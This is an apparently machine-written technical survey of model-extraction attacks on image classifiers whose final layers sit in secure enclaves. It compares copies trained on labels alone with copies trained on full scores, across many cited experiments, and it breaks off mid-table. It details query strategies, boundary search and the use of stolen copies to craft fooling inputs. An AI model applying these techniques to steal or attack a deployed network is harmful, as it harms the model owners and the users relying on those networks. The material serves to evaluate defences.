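# How closely label-only distillation copies neural network layers shielded in secure hardware

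## The protected layers, the attacker's view and the measures of a copy

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, hold what it has learned. When a company ships a network inside a phone app, the weights are included, and the phone's owner can in principle copy them. One defence is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the device's owner cannot read. Phones usually use TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm, and some desktop and server processors use Intel's SGX. The company sends the weights encrypted and the enclave decrypts them inside, so the owner can get the network's answers but cannot read its weights.

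Many designs put only a few layers, often the last ones, in the enclave. These form the shielded block, and the others are the exposed layers. An attacker who wants the whole network has to rebuild the shielded block from outside by feeding in inputs and training a replacement on the answers. In the strictest designs, an answer is a single label, such as "cat", with no score. The protected network is called the victim, and the replacement is called the copy (papers also call it a surrogate, student or clone).

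### Why only part of the network goes into the enclave

The main reason is speed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) states that running a whole network in an enclave can increase the delay to as much as 50 times the normal level. The figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which tested standard image classifiers in an SGX enclave and found that an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) handled at least 50 times as many inputs per second. Part of that gap is the difference in speed between an ordinary processor and a GPU, which the enclave could not use. The rest comes from the enclave itself, which had 128 MB of protected memory, slowed down badly once a network outgrew that, and gained nothing noticeable from running several threads at once. The figure therefore applies to Intel hardware in 2018 and was not measured on a phone.

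Later figures are similar. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that disguises the weights so that an ordinary GPU can do the work. It takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected network and is 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. Multiplying those ranges suggests that full shielding is very roughly 20 to 45 times slower than no protection. Newer server processors have much larger secure memories, but phones and laptops mostly do not.

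*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that runs an entire language model under TrustZone and lets the enclave take turns with the normal operating system on the phone's neural accelerator. In *SoK*, an overview of attacks and defences for on-device AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give its overhead as 5.2 to 28.3% on the wait for the first piece of text and 1.3 to 4.9% on generating the rest. If such systems spread, the case for partial shielding will be much weaker. Huang and colleagues doubt that they will spread quickly, because mobile platforms still lack widely adopted software that would let developers use enclaves this way without special effort.

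With only a few megabytes of secure memory, a designer has to choose which layers to shield. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, argued for the last ones. Early layers pick up general features, such as the colours in a picture, which carry over from one task to another. Late layers hold what is specific to the task, such as whose face it is, and they also leak the most about the training data. The last layer also fits in secure memory, since an output layer for 1,000 classes needs about 4 MiB and the test board had 16. Shielding that layer alone added around 3% to the processor time of an inference. Shielding as many layers as would fit raised the time up to tenfold, though much of that was the one-off time needed to start the enclave. Shielding the last layers is also convenient to engineer, because data enter the enclave once per input and the final scores are computed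 inside it, so the enclave can withhold them.

Mo and colleagues tested membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. On AlexNet, a small image classifier, trained on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, hiding the last layer cut the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference. This result is strong evidence about privacy but weak evidence about copying, because a layer that reveals the training data can still be easy to retrain from outside. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same design against copying.

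### What the attacker holds

The attacker is the device's owner, or malicious software with the owner's powers. Mao and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything on the device except the enclave, including the operating system, the GPU and ordinary memory. The network can be written as $F(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the exposed layers and $h$ is the shielded block. The attacker can read every weight in $g$ but can see only the output of $h$. They can also read the boundary activations $g(x)$, the numbers that the exposed layers pass to the shielded block, because in a design like DarkneTZ these travel through a buffer in shared memory. The attacker could in principle write their own numbers into the buffer, including ones that no real picture would produce.

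The attacker also doesn't have to train a copy from scratch, because developers often build an app's network by adapting a public pre-trained model with private data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the same public model, or an equivalent one, and can work out the victim's architecture. The attacker loads the public model and overwrites the layers they can read with the victim's real weights, so hardly any weights start out random. They then train the result on the victim's outputs.

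Papers differ widely on the query budget, the number of answers an attacker can get. Zhang and colleagues assume a budget under 1% of the size of the training data, which would be fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set with 50,000 training pictures. Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries on any inputs. The looser assumption seems more realistic for a network on the attacker's own phone, since a phone left plugged in for eight hours yields nearly 29,000 labels at one answer per second. An app could try to limit its answers, but the attacker controls the system it runs on. Collecting the answers is also practical. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of the field by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that modified apps to record pairs of inputs and outputs and trained substitute networks on them. Across ten real apps, inputs designed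 to fool the substitutes also fooled the originals about two times in three.

The designers of these systems do not promise to prevent any of this. They aim to leave the attacker no better off than if the whole network sat in the enclave and only labels came out. Zhang and colleagues treat this fully shielded baseline, which papers call black-box, as the upper bound on the security that partial shielding can offer. Mao and colleagues state that they do not defend against attacks that need only a working model. Even a perfect enclave therefore cannot protect what an attacker can learn from the labels.

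### Whether real apps return only labels

A classifier ends by computing one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The full vector of logits or probabilities is a soft output. A hard label is the most likely class (the argmax) without a score.

Designs differ in which outputs leave the enclave. Amulet returns the label and keeps the scores inside. Every restricted version of DarkneTZ's output that Mo and colleagues tested still released some confidence scores, whether for the top class, the top five, or all classes. Penetralium, a 2024 system that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, releases slightly distorted probabilities.

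Most of the evidence that label-only output is normal comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues. For each of eight common on-device tasks, including text, speech and face recognition, they picked three of the most downloaded Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They checked the apps' outputs by hand and found that all 24 returned only the prediction and kept the model's confidence as an intermediate result.

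This evidence is thin, because some apps appear under more than one task and the list contains only 20 different names. Those 20 are not a random sample of all such apps, and even if they were, finding none that releases scores would be compatible with about one app in seven doing so. The outputs of several tasks are also not clearly labels, since a speech recogniser returns a sentence and a hand tracker returns positions.

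A bigger caution is that a device's owner may be able to read more than an app returns on the screen. If the app runs its network in ordinary memory, the confidence scores sit there as intermediate results, and an owner with the right tools can read them. The survey therefore supports the narrower but useful claim that apps like these could work without passing scores to the outside, so an enclave could withhold the scores without breaking the apps. It does not establish that device owners can read only labels from today's apps.

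### Training a copy on scores and on labels

Distillation means training one network to match the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where they used the method to compress a large network into a small one that takes less compute to run. They argued that much of what a network has learned shows up in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. A picture of a BMW, for example, has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. This ranking is lost when the network returns only a hard label, its top answer, instead of a soft output, the probabilities for all the answers.

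The arithmetic shows what that costs. Let the copy's logits for an input be $z_1, z_2, \dots$ Softmax turns them into probabilities

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities more visible. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy between a target $y$ and the copy's output:

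$$C = -\sum_i y_i \log q_i$$

If the attacker has only a hard label, the target is one-hot: 1 for the class $c$ that the victim named and 0 for every other class. At $T = 1$ the loss and its gradient, which gives the change in the loss per unit change in each logit, are

$$C_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_c, \qquad \frac{\partial C_{\text{hard}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - y_i$$

If the attacker has the full scores, the target is the victim's own distribution $p$, softened at the same temperature as the copy's:

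$$C_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad \frac{\partial C_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Apart from the factor $1/T$, both gradients have the form of the copy's probabilities minus the target. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative entry raises the logit.

Only an attacker who sees the victim's scores can make use of temperature. This attacker can soften the victim's probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to one. At very high temperatures, the soft gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the copy's logits and the victim's (provided both sets average to zero), so training amounts to matching logits. Temperature has no effect on the one-hot targets of a label-only attacker, because zero and one stay the same when raised to any positive power.

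Suppose the victim's output for a picture is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), so class 2 is close behind class 1 and class 3 is very unlikely. An enclave that returns only the label turns this into (1, 0, 0). The table gives the gradients at $T = 1$ for an untrained copy that assigns one third to each class and for a copy that already matches the victim perfectly.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
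| Undecided copy, trained on full scores | −0.22 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| Undecided copy, trained on the label | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Perfect copy, trained on full scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect copy, trained on the label | −0.45 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

Training on full scores makes the undecided copy raise its score for class 2 a little and lower its score for class 3. Training on the label lowers both scores by the same amount, because (1, 0, 0) gives both classes zero. In the last row, training on the label moves a perfect copy away from the victim's scores on this input by making it more confident than the victim. The label would have been the same if the victim's output had been (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

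Closeness between two classes shows the attacker where the victim's behaviour changes. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image lies near the decision boundary between them. A label-only attacker can still find that boundary, but needs more queries. If a picture is labelled as one class and a slightly altered copy as another, the attacker learns from two answers roughly what one set of scores would have shown. More generally, Hinton and colleagues say that soft targets with probability spread over several classes provide much more information per training example than hard targets. How much an attacker loses by seeing only labels therefore depends heavily on the query budget.

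Their experiments with handwritten digits illustrate how much information soft outputs can carry. A small network trained normally made 146 errors on the test set. The same network made 74 when it also had to match the outputs of a larger network at a temperature of 20, and the larger network made 67. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected one number, the copy's built-in bias against answering "3", the copy recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for other digits, information that hard labels for the same pictures would have almost entirely lacked.

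These numbers do not measure how much an attacker loses by seeing only labels. The plain small network that made 146 errors was trained on the true labels, whereas an attacker trains on the victim's labels, including the wrong ones. That network also lacked the safeguards against overfitting that the large one had.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Whether a copy is good depends on what the thief wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives. A thief who wants to use the network without paying for its development needs a copy that gives correct answers, while one who wants to study the victim network in order to attack it, for instance with inputs that fool it, needs a copy that behaves as the victim does.

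The first aim calls for accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The second calls for fidelity, the share of test inputs on which copy and victim give the same label, including those that the victim gets wrong. With $O$ for the victim's label, $\hat{O}$ for the copy's and $y$ for the truth,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)]$$

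As long as the victim model makes mistakes, a copy cannot be both perfectly faithful and perfectly accurate, because a faithful copy has to repeat those mistakes. Measured fidelity and accuracy also depend on the inputs. For example, a copy can agree with its victim on ordinary photographs but disagree on strange ones.

Functional equivalence is the strictest measure of how closely a copy's behaviour matches the victim's, because it requires the same output on every possible input. A copy can reach 100% fidelity on a test set without meeting this standard, since it may still differ on other inputs. Functionally equivalent networks can also have different weights. In the common type of network that uses ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero), one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing the network's behaviour.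 An attacker who sees only labels also can't recover how confident the victim is, because doubling all of a network's logits makes it more confident everywhere but changes none of its labels. At best, they can recover where the victim switches from one answer to another. Training on the victim's answers usually produces a copy that is well short of functional equivalence, even when those answers include full scores.

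Many experiments report only accuracy, which is a loose guide to fidelity. If a victim is right on 80% of inputs and its copy on 75%, the two can agree on as few as 55% of inputs or as many as 95%. Agreement is highest when the copy gets wrong every input that the victim gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answers. They then differ only on the 5% of inputs that the victim alone gets right. Agreement is lowest when they never err on the same input, because they then differ on the 20% that the victim gets wrong and the 25% that the copy gets wrong.

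In general, for accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 1,

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If two networks' errors were statistically independent, their fidelity would be near the bottom of the range. In the example, both would be right on 60% of inputs and both wrong on 5%, so fidelity would be between 60% and 65%. The range is narrow only when both networks are very accurate. With accuracies of 98% and 97%, fidelity must be between 95% and 99%.

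## Image classifiers copied from labels and from full scores

Several research groups have directly measured what an attacker loses by seeing only an image classifier's labels. They attacked each classifier twice, once with its labels and once with its full probabilities, and kept everything else the same. They hid the whole network, so their results describe the fully shielded baseline.

### Early tests with truncated outputs

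Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, studied an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training data. The attacker sends the victim many unrelated photographs and trains a copy on the answers, which were full probabilities in most of the experiments. One victim was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, trained on Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object. It classified 78.8% of the test pictures correctly. The copy had the same architecture and started from public weights trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. After 60,000 queries with random ImageNet photographs, the copy reached 75.4%, even though only 42% of the Caltech256 categories also appear in ImageNet.

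Orekondy and colleagues then limited the outputs that the same victim returned, using up to 40,000 queries. A copy trained on labels alone reached 76 to 84% of the accuracy of one trained on full probabilities. This rose to 91% when the victim released the probabilities of its top two classes, and to 96% with the top five. Rounding every probability to two decimal places reduced accuracy by about 1%. Much of the loss therefore comes from hiding the second-ranked class, and a defence that only rounds or trims the scores gives very little protection.

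If a copy trained on full scores reaches about 75% accuracy, these ratios imply that a label-only copy would reach roughly 57 to 63% and make nearly twice as many mistakes as the victim. Orekondy and colleagues nevertheless called the effect of less informative outputs minimal, which fits their results for rounded scores much better than their results for labels alone.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, called the same kind of loss catastrophic. When they ran existing attacks with hard labels instead of soft outputs, performance dropped by up to 30.5%. They blamed the drops on missing information about runner-up classes and on overfitting. A copy trained on one-hot labels for pictures unlike the victim's training data tends to memorise those labels and then does worse on new pictures.

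Their attack addresses each problem. In one example, a bird classifier gave an ImageNet photograph a 13.6% probability of being an Anna's hummingbird and 11.7% of being a common yellowthroat. A label would have revealed only the hummingbird. To recover a runner-up class, the attacker uses the half-trained copy to estimate which region of the picture supports the top answer, covers a rectangle there with random pixels, and queries the victim with the altered picture. If the label changes, the attacker has learned another class that the victim detected in the picture. If it doesn't, the copy was probably relying on the wrong region, and training on both versions helps correct that.

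To counter overfitting, the attacker uses self-distillation, which trains the copy on its own earlier outputs and needs no queries to the victim. The attacker makes several versions of a picture with random patches erased, averages the copy's probabilities across them, and uses the average as a soft target for the next round of training.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four ResNet-34 victims that returned only labels, with 30,000 queries drawn from ImageNet. The table compares their best copy on each dataset with one made by the Knockoff Nets method. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and CUBS200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

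| Dataset (classes) | Victim's accuracy | Knockoff Nets copy: accuracy / fidelity | Best Black-Box Dissector copy: accuracy / fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10) | 96.5% | 84.5% / 85.0% | 91.6% / 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 91.6% | 74.4% / 75.3% | 80.5% / 82.1% |
| Caltech256 (256) | 78.4% | 55.3% / 57.6% | 63.8% / 66.3% |
| CUBS200 (200) | 77.1% | 28.0% / 30.0% | 44.4% / 48.5% |

Knockoff Nets' result of 55.3% on Caltech256 is close to the range that the truncation test implies. The new attack recovers several points on every dataset, but on bird species it still barely exceeds half of the victim's accuracy.

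Some of the accuracy the attack recovers has little to do with hidden information. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the targeted erasing cut accuracy from 80.5% to 76.1%, and erasing random patches instead raised it only to 77.1%, so the choice of region matters. Leaving out self-distillation lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Doubling the weight decay, a standard training setting that discourages large weights, raised the full attack's accuracy by 1.2 points. The measured gap between copies trained on labels and copies trained on scores therefore depends partly on how well the attacker has tuned the training on labels.

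### Paired measurements of accuracy and fidelity

Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, proposed a way to detect copying attacks from their queries. To test it, they ran several attacks with labels and with probabilities, and measured both fidelity and accuracy. The victims were two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 (94.4% accurate) and one on CIFAR-100 (76.4%). Each attack had 50,000 queries, and the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training settings.

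The most successful attack sent pictures from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The copy of the CIFAR-10 victim reached 78.9% accuracy when trained on probabilities and 71.3% when trained on labels alone. Fidelity fell by about the same amount, from 80.2% to 72.4%. The drop was much larger for the CIFAR-100 victim, with accuracy falling from 60.4% to 32.9%. Fidelity fell from 64.9% to 34.6%, meaning the label-only copy disagreed with the victim on almost two pictures out of three.

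Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 victim with pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. With probabilities, these pictures gave 79.9% accuracy, slightly better than TinyImageNet, but with labels they gave 66.9%, which was worse than TinyImageNet. The likely reason is that a ten-class victim must assign even a picture of an apple to one of its classes, perhaps "frog" or "bird", and the label alone doesn't show how uncertain that choice is. Probabilities show how the victim divides its scores among the classes, which is useful even for a picture that belongs to none of them. An attacker with only labels therefore has to choose pictures more carefully.

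The same figures show the minimum share of test pictures on which a copy repeats the victim's mistakes. Copy and victim agree either when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. They can't both be right more often than the copy is right, so the minimum is fidelity minus the copy's accuracy. When the CIFAR-100 victim was attacked with TinyImageNet, the copy trained on probabilities repeated the victim's mistakes on at least 4.5% of test pictures, and the copy trained on labels did so on at least 1.7%. The victim was wrong on 23.6%. The true shares could be higher for both copies, so these minimums don't prove that training on scores passes on more of the victim's mistakes, though one would expect it to.

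### Copies that start from generated pictures

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker a much better starting point. Their attacker starts with only the names of the victim's classes and uses prompts such as "a photo of a church" to generate 200,000 pictures for each dataset with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The attacker trains a copy, by default a ResNet-18, on these pictures, with the prompted class as the label. The attacker queries the victim only after this training, once for each picture in a selected subset, and trains the copy further on the answers.

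With 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim that had 93.9% accuracy, the copy reached 81.5% accuracy using labels and 88.8% using soft outputs. With 150,000 queries to a CIFAR-100 victim that had 79.9% accuracy, the copy reached 60.5% using labels and 72.3% using soft outputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure fidelity in these experiments.

Much of this accuracy came from the generator. Before its first query, the copy already scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels added about one point and 5,000 sets of scores added about eight. On CIFAR-100, the labels added 15 points and the scores 27. Scores contributed about nine times as much as labels on CIFAR-10, even though the final accuracies were close. For a shielded network on a phone, a copy's accuracy alone can't show how much the enclave has leaked, because some of that accuracy may be available to anyone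 with an image generator.

The copy's architecture also affects its accuracy. When Shi and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 copy with other standard networks, label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 80.4% to 84.4%. That four-point spread is more than half the accuracy gap between copies trained on labels and copies trained on full scores.

The extra information in scores does not easily explain the results on some smaller datasets. On ImageSquawk, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the copy reached 73.6% accuracy after 30 queries with labels and 83.6% with scores. Thirty sets of ten scores contain only 300 numbers, which seems too few to teach a network so much more about birds. Further training on a few dozen one-hot labels may instead damage the copy, while soft targets leave most of what it has learned intact. The copy's accuracy before any queries would show whether this is right. Without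 that figure, these results are weak evidence about how much information is lost when only labels are returned.

### Why the competing attacks stayed near chance

Shi and colleagues compared their method with five earlier attacks that generate their own query images. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 queries, the best of the five reached 12.6% accuracy from labels, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, with 150,000 queries, the best reached 1.3%, compared with 1% for guessing. These results alone seem to suggest that returning only labels protects a model well.

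The query budgets explain most of the gap. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of queries that three of these attacks normally use: 20 million for DFME, 30 million for MAZE and 4 billion for ZSDB3KD. A budget of 5,000 is smaller by factors of 4,000, 6,000 and 800,000. The attacks need so many queries because they start with an untrained image generator and improve it as the copy learns. Shi and colleagues inspected the images that two of the attacks produced after 5,000 queries and found them close to random noise. When they gave the competing attacks 100 times as many queries, their own method still finished more than 20 points ahead, but on CIFAR-10 that meant 500,000 queries, a fortieth of DFME's usual budget.

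DFME and MAZE have a further disadvantage when they see only labels, because they estimate how the victim's scores change when a picture changes slightly, and a slight change usually leaves the label the same. But all five methods also failed at these budgets when they saw full scores. The best reached 13.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.75% on CIFAR-100. Their failure with labels is therefore not evidence that hiding scores protects a network.

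Attacks of this type can work with labels alone, given enough queries. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu adapted them to hard labels in 2022 with a method called DFMS-HL. Yuan and colleagues point out that this method still needs either real pictures from a related dataset or synthetic pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. Their own attack, DFHL-RS, needs neither. It trains a generator to make pictures that the current copy assigns to chosen classes, alters them to make the copy's predictions less certain, and uses the victim model to label the results.

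Their CIFAR-10 victim was a ResNet-18 that its makers had trained to resist inputs designed to fool it, which lowered its ordinary accuracy to 82.6%. The copy, trained on 38.4 million labels, reached 77.9%. On CIFAR-100, the victim reached 56.8% and the copy 51.9%. The CIFAR-10 copy also acquired much of the victim's resistance. Under a standard set of attacks, it classified 39.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 47.9% for the victim. Halving the query budget lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

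Whether an attacker can practically collect 38.4 million labels depends on how fast the victim model answers. At one answer per second, collecting them would take 444 days. A small classifier that handles 1,000 pictures per second would supply them in 11 hours.

### Whether the gap depends on classes and queries

The table lists the paired results. The last column shows the label-only copy's accuracy divided by that of the copy trained on scores, because Orekondy and colleagues reported their result that way. Fidelity is in brackets where the experimenters measured it.

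| Experiment | Victim's data (classes) | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Copy from scores | Copy from labels | Gap in accuracy (points) | Labels ÷ scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues | Caltech256 (256) | 78.8% | up to 40,000 | – | – | – | 76–84% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, TinyImageNet queries | CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.4% | 50,000 | 78.9% (80.2%) | 71.3% (72.4%) | 7.6 | 90% |
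| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-100 queries | CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.4% | 50,000 | 79.9% (81.4%) | 66.9% (68.0%) | 13.0 | 84% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, TinyImageNet queries | CIFAR-100 (100) | 76.4% | 50,000 | 60.4% (64.9%) | 32.9% (34.6%) | 27.5 | 54% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-100 (100) | 76.4% | 50,000 | 51.1% (54.6%) | 23.2% (24.7%) | 27.9 | 45% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10) | 93.9% | 5,000 | 88.8% | 81.5% | 7.3 | 92% |
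| Shi and colleagues | ImageNette (10) | 92.3% | 1,000 | 83.9% | 70.0% | 13.9 | 83% |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageFruit (10) | 78.5% | 130 | 70.8% | 62.4% | 8.4 | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageYellow (10) | 90.8% | 50 | 82.4% | 64.1% | 18.3 | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageSquawk (10) | 92.5% | 30 | 83.6% | 73.6% | 10.0 | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100) | 79.9% | 150,000 | 72.3% | 60.5% | 11.8 | 84% |
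| Shi and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 64.6% | 200,000 | 58.5% | 46.0% | 12.5 | 79% |

The pair of TinyImageNet attacks by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues is the cleanest test of how the number of classes affects the gap between label and full-score copies, because both attacks used the same architecture, query pictures and budget. Going from 10 classes to 100 increased the gap from 7.6 to 27.5 points. An increase is expected because 50,000 queries return each label 5,000 times on average with a ten-class victim, but only 500 times with a 100-class victim, while a set of scores carries some information about every class on every query. The results of Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet also show a larger gap with more classes, although it grows much less. Their larger datasets also had 30 to 40 times as many queries, which probably limited the increase.

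The number of classes only partly explains how well copying from labels works. Caltech256 has the most classes in the table, yet labels worked better there than in the CIFAR-100 attacks by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues. Orekondy and colleagues started their Caltech256 copy from ImageNet weights, so it could already tell many kinds of object apart. Wang and colleagues also got better label-only results on Caltech256 than on the bird dataset CUBS200, which has fewer classes. Bird species look alike, and only about 1% of those in CUBS200 appear among ImageNet's categories. The number of distinctions the copy still has to learn from the victim, and how fine they are, probably matter more than the number of classes.

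The evidence on how the number of queries matters is weaker, because most of these experiments compared labels with scores at only one budget per dataset. Orekondy and colleagues varied the budget and found that labels gave 76 to 84% of the full-score accuracy throughout, so extra queries did not close the gap at budgets below 40,000. Shi and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget on CIFAR-10 and reached 87.9% at 200,000 queries. If that curve used labels, as its accuracies suggest, 200,000 labels still gave slightly lower accuracy than 5,000 sets of scores. The curve is only a rough guide, though, because they describe it as reaching 87% at 5,000 queries, while their main label-only result at that budget is 81.5%.

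Full scores can add much less at tens of millions of queries. The copies by Yuan and colleagues came within 5 points of their victims on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so full scores could have improved on them by more than 5 points only by making the copy better than the victim. This is unusual, but it happened when Orekondy and colleagues queried their Caltech256 victim with its own training pictures. The copy reached 82.6% against the victim's 78.8%, because soft targets reduced overfitting. The gap between copying from labels and copying from full scores therefore seems to shrink, along with the large effect of the number of classes, but only at budgets hundreds of times larger than those in most of the paired experiments.

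### How labels near a boundary can replace scores

An attacker can buy back some of the missing information by choosing pictures near a decision boundary. Take two pictures, $x_0$ and $x_1$, to which the victim gives different labels, and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The label changes somewhere between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. The attacker queries the halfway blend, keeps the half whose endpoints have different labels, and repeats. After $k$ queries, the attacker has located a label change to within $2^{-k}$ of the distance between the pictures, so seven queries locate it to better than 1%.

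A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If the boundary between two classes is flat in some small region, an attacker who sees only labels needs 3,072 points on it to fix its position and direction. Each point takes seven labels to find, for a total of about 21,500 queries. An attacker who sees logits needs only 3,073 queries if the network behaves linearly in that region: one for the original picture and one after slightly changing each number in turn. The label-only attacker therefore needs about seven times as many queries for a single patch of boundary. In practice, the boundary has far too many patches to map a whole network this way, so both attackers train a copy on scattered points and rely on it to predict the network's output elsewhere.

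A cruder method is to add random noise to one picture many times and count the labels the victim returns. If 40 of 100 noisy versions come back as class 2, the picture is near the boundary with class 2. The count has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, and it measures how much of the space around the picture belongs to class 2 rather than the victim's confidence.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that well-chosen labels help. Their second queries on partly erased pictures came out of the same total of 30,000, and they still raised accuracy. Yuan and colleagues look for boundaries more directly. They alter a picture in small steps so that the copy becomes less and less certain:

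$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(q(x_t))\big)$$

Here $q$ is the copy's set of probabilities, $H$ is their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and $\alpha$ is the step size. After ten steps the attacker queries the victim for a label. In a test that started from 5,000 real pictures, a copy trained this way reached 49.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for an older method that pushes pictures towards equal probability for all ten classes. The older method clusters its pictures around the few places where all the classes meet, whereas maximising entropy spreads them along the boundaries between two or three similar classes, where most of the victim's close decisions lie.

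Searching near boundaries works poorly if the pictures are too alike. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested two attacks that start with 500 real CIFAR-10 pictures and grow them into 50,000 queries by repeatedly making small changes designed to alter the copy's answers. Copies trained on labels reached only about 34% accuracy, less than half that of copies trained with the same number of queries using unrelated TinyImageNet photographs. Training on probabilities instead raised accuracy only to 41 to 43%, so the lack of variety in the pictures limited these attacks much more than the lack of probabilities did.

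### Where copies and victims disagree

An overall fidelity figure doesn't show which pictures the copy and the victim disagree on. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues sorted test pictures by difficulty, counting a picture as harder the later in training the victim's answer to it stopped changing. Easy pictures are mostly typical examples of their class, and hard ones tend to lie near the borders between classes. The victims are also less accurate on harder pictures. For MobileNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, the easiest of ten groups held 41% of the test pictures, and the network classified 99.9% of them correctly. The hardest group held 7% of the pictures, and the network classified 55% of those correctly.

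Fidelity fell as the pictures became harder in every attack tested. Copies also agreed with the victim much more often on pictures that the victim classified correctly than on those it got wrong. In the hardest groups, copies made from ordinary photographs often disagreed with the victim about individual pictures but were nearly as accurate, because they got some pictures right that the victim got wrong. Such disagreements matter mostly to a thief who wants to study the victim's weaknesses.

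Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured this pattern only for copies trained on full probabilities. Label-only copies probably do even worse on hard pictures, because a label leaves out the most information when two classes are nearly tied. This is an inference from the label-only copies' lower overall fidelity.

Shi and colleagues trained two copies of a CIFAR-10 victim, one on labels and the other on soft outputs, with a budget of 150,000 queries each. They then used the copies to design pictures that would fool the victim, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Hiding the scores made almost no difference to a simple method that alters the picture in a single step, which fooled the victim 63.5% of the time with the label-only copy and 64.0% with the other. It reduced the success of a method that takes many small steps and follows the copy's boundary more closely, from 98.7%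 with the copy trained on soft outputs to 70.8% with the label-only copy.

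## Why copies trained on full scores still disagree with the original

Withholding scores accounts for only part of the disagreement between a copy and its victim. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used ordinary photographs and full probabilities to copy a CIFAR-10 victim, and the copies still disagreed with it on almost one test picture in five. Unsuitable query pictures account for some of that, but copies disagree with their victims even when the attacker has the right pictures, the right architecture and every score. A label-only copy should therefore be compared with the best score-trained copy, not with perfect agreement.

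### How much agreement the victim's answers add

Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy a victim model with 193 million weights, trained on one billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the victim's first answer was right for 84.2% of pictures, and the right answer was among its top five for 97.2%. The attacker had no Instagram pictures but could query the victim with either a tenth or all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues also trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the victim. The table gives top-five accuracy and top-five fidelity, which are more lenient than the usual measures.

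| Copy and share of ImageNet used | Trained on ImageNet's labels: accuracy / fidelity | Trained on the victim's scores: accuracy / fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 10% | 81.9% / 83.0% | 82.7% / 84.2% |
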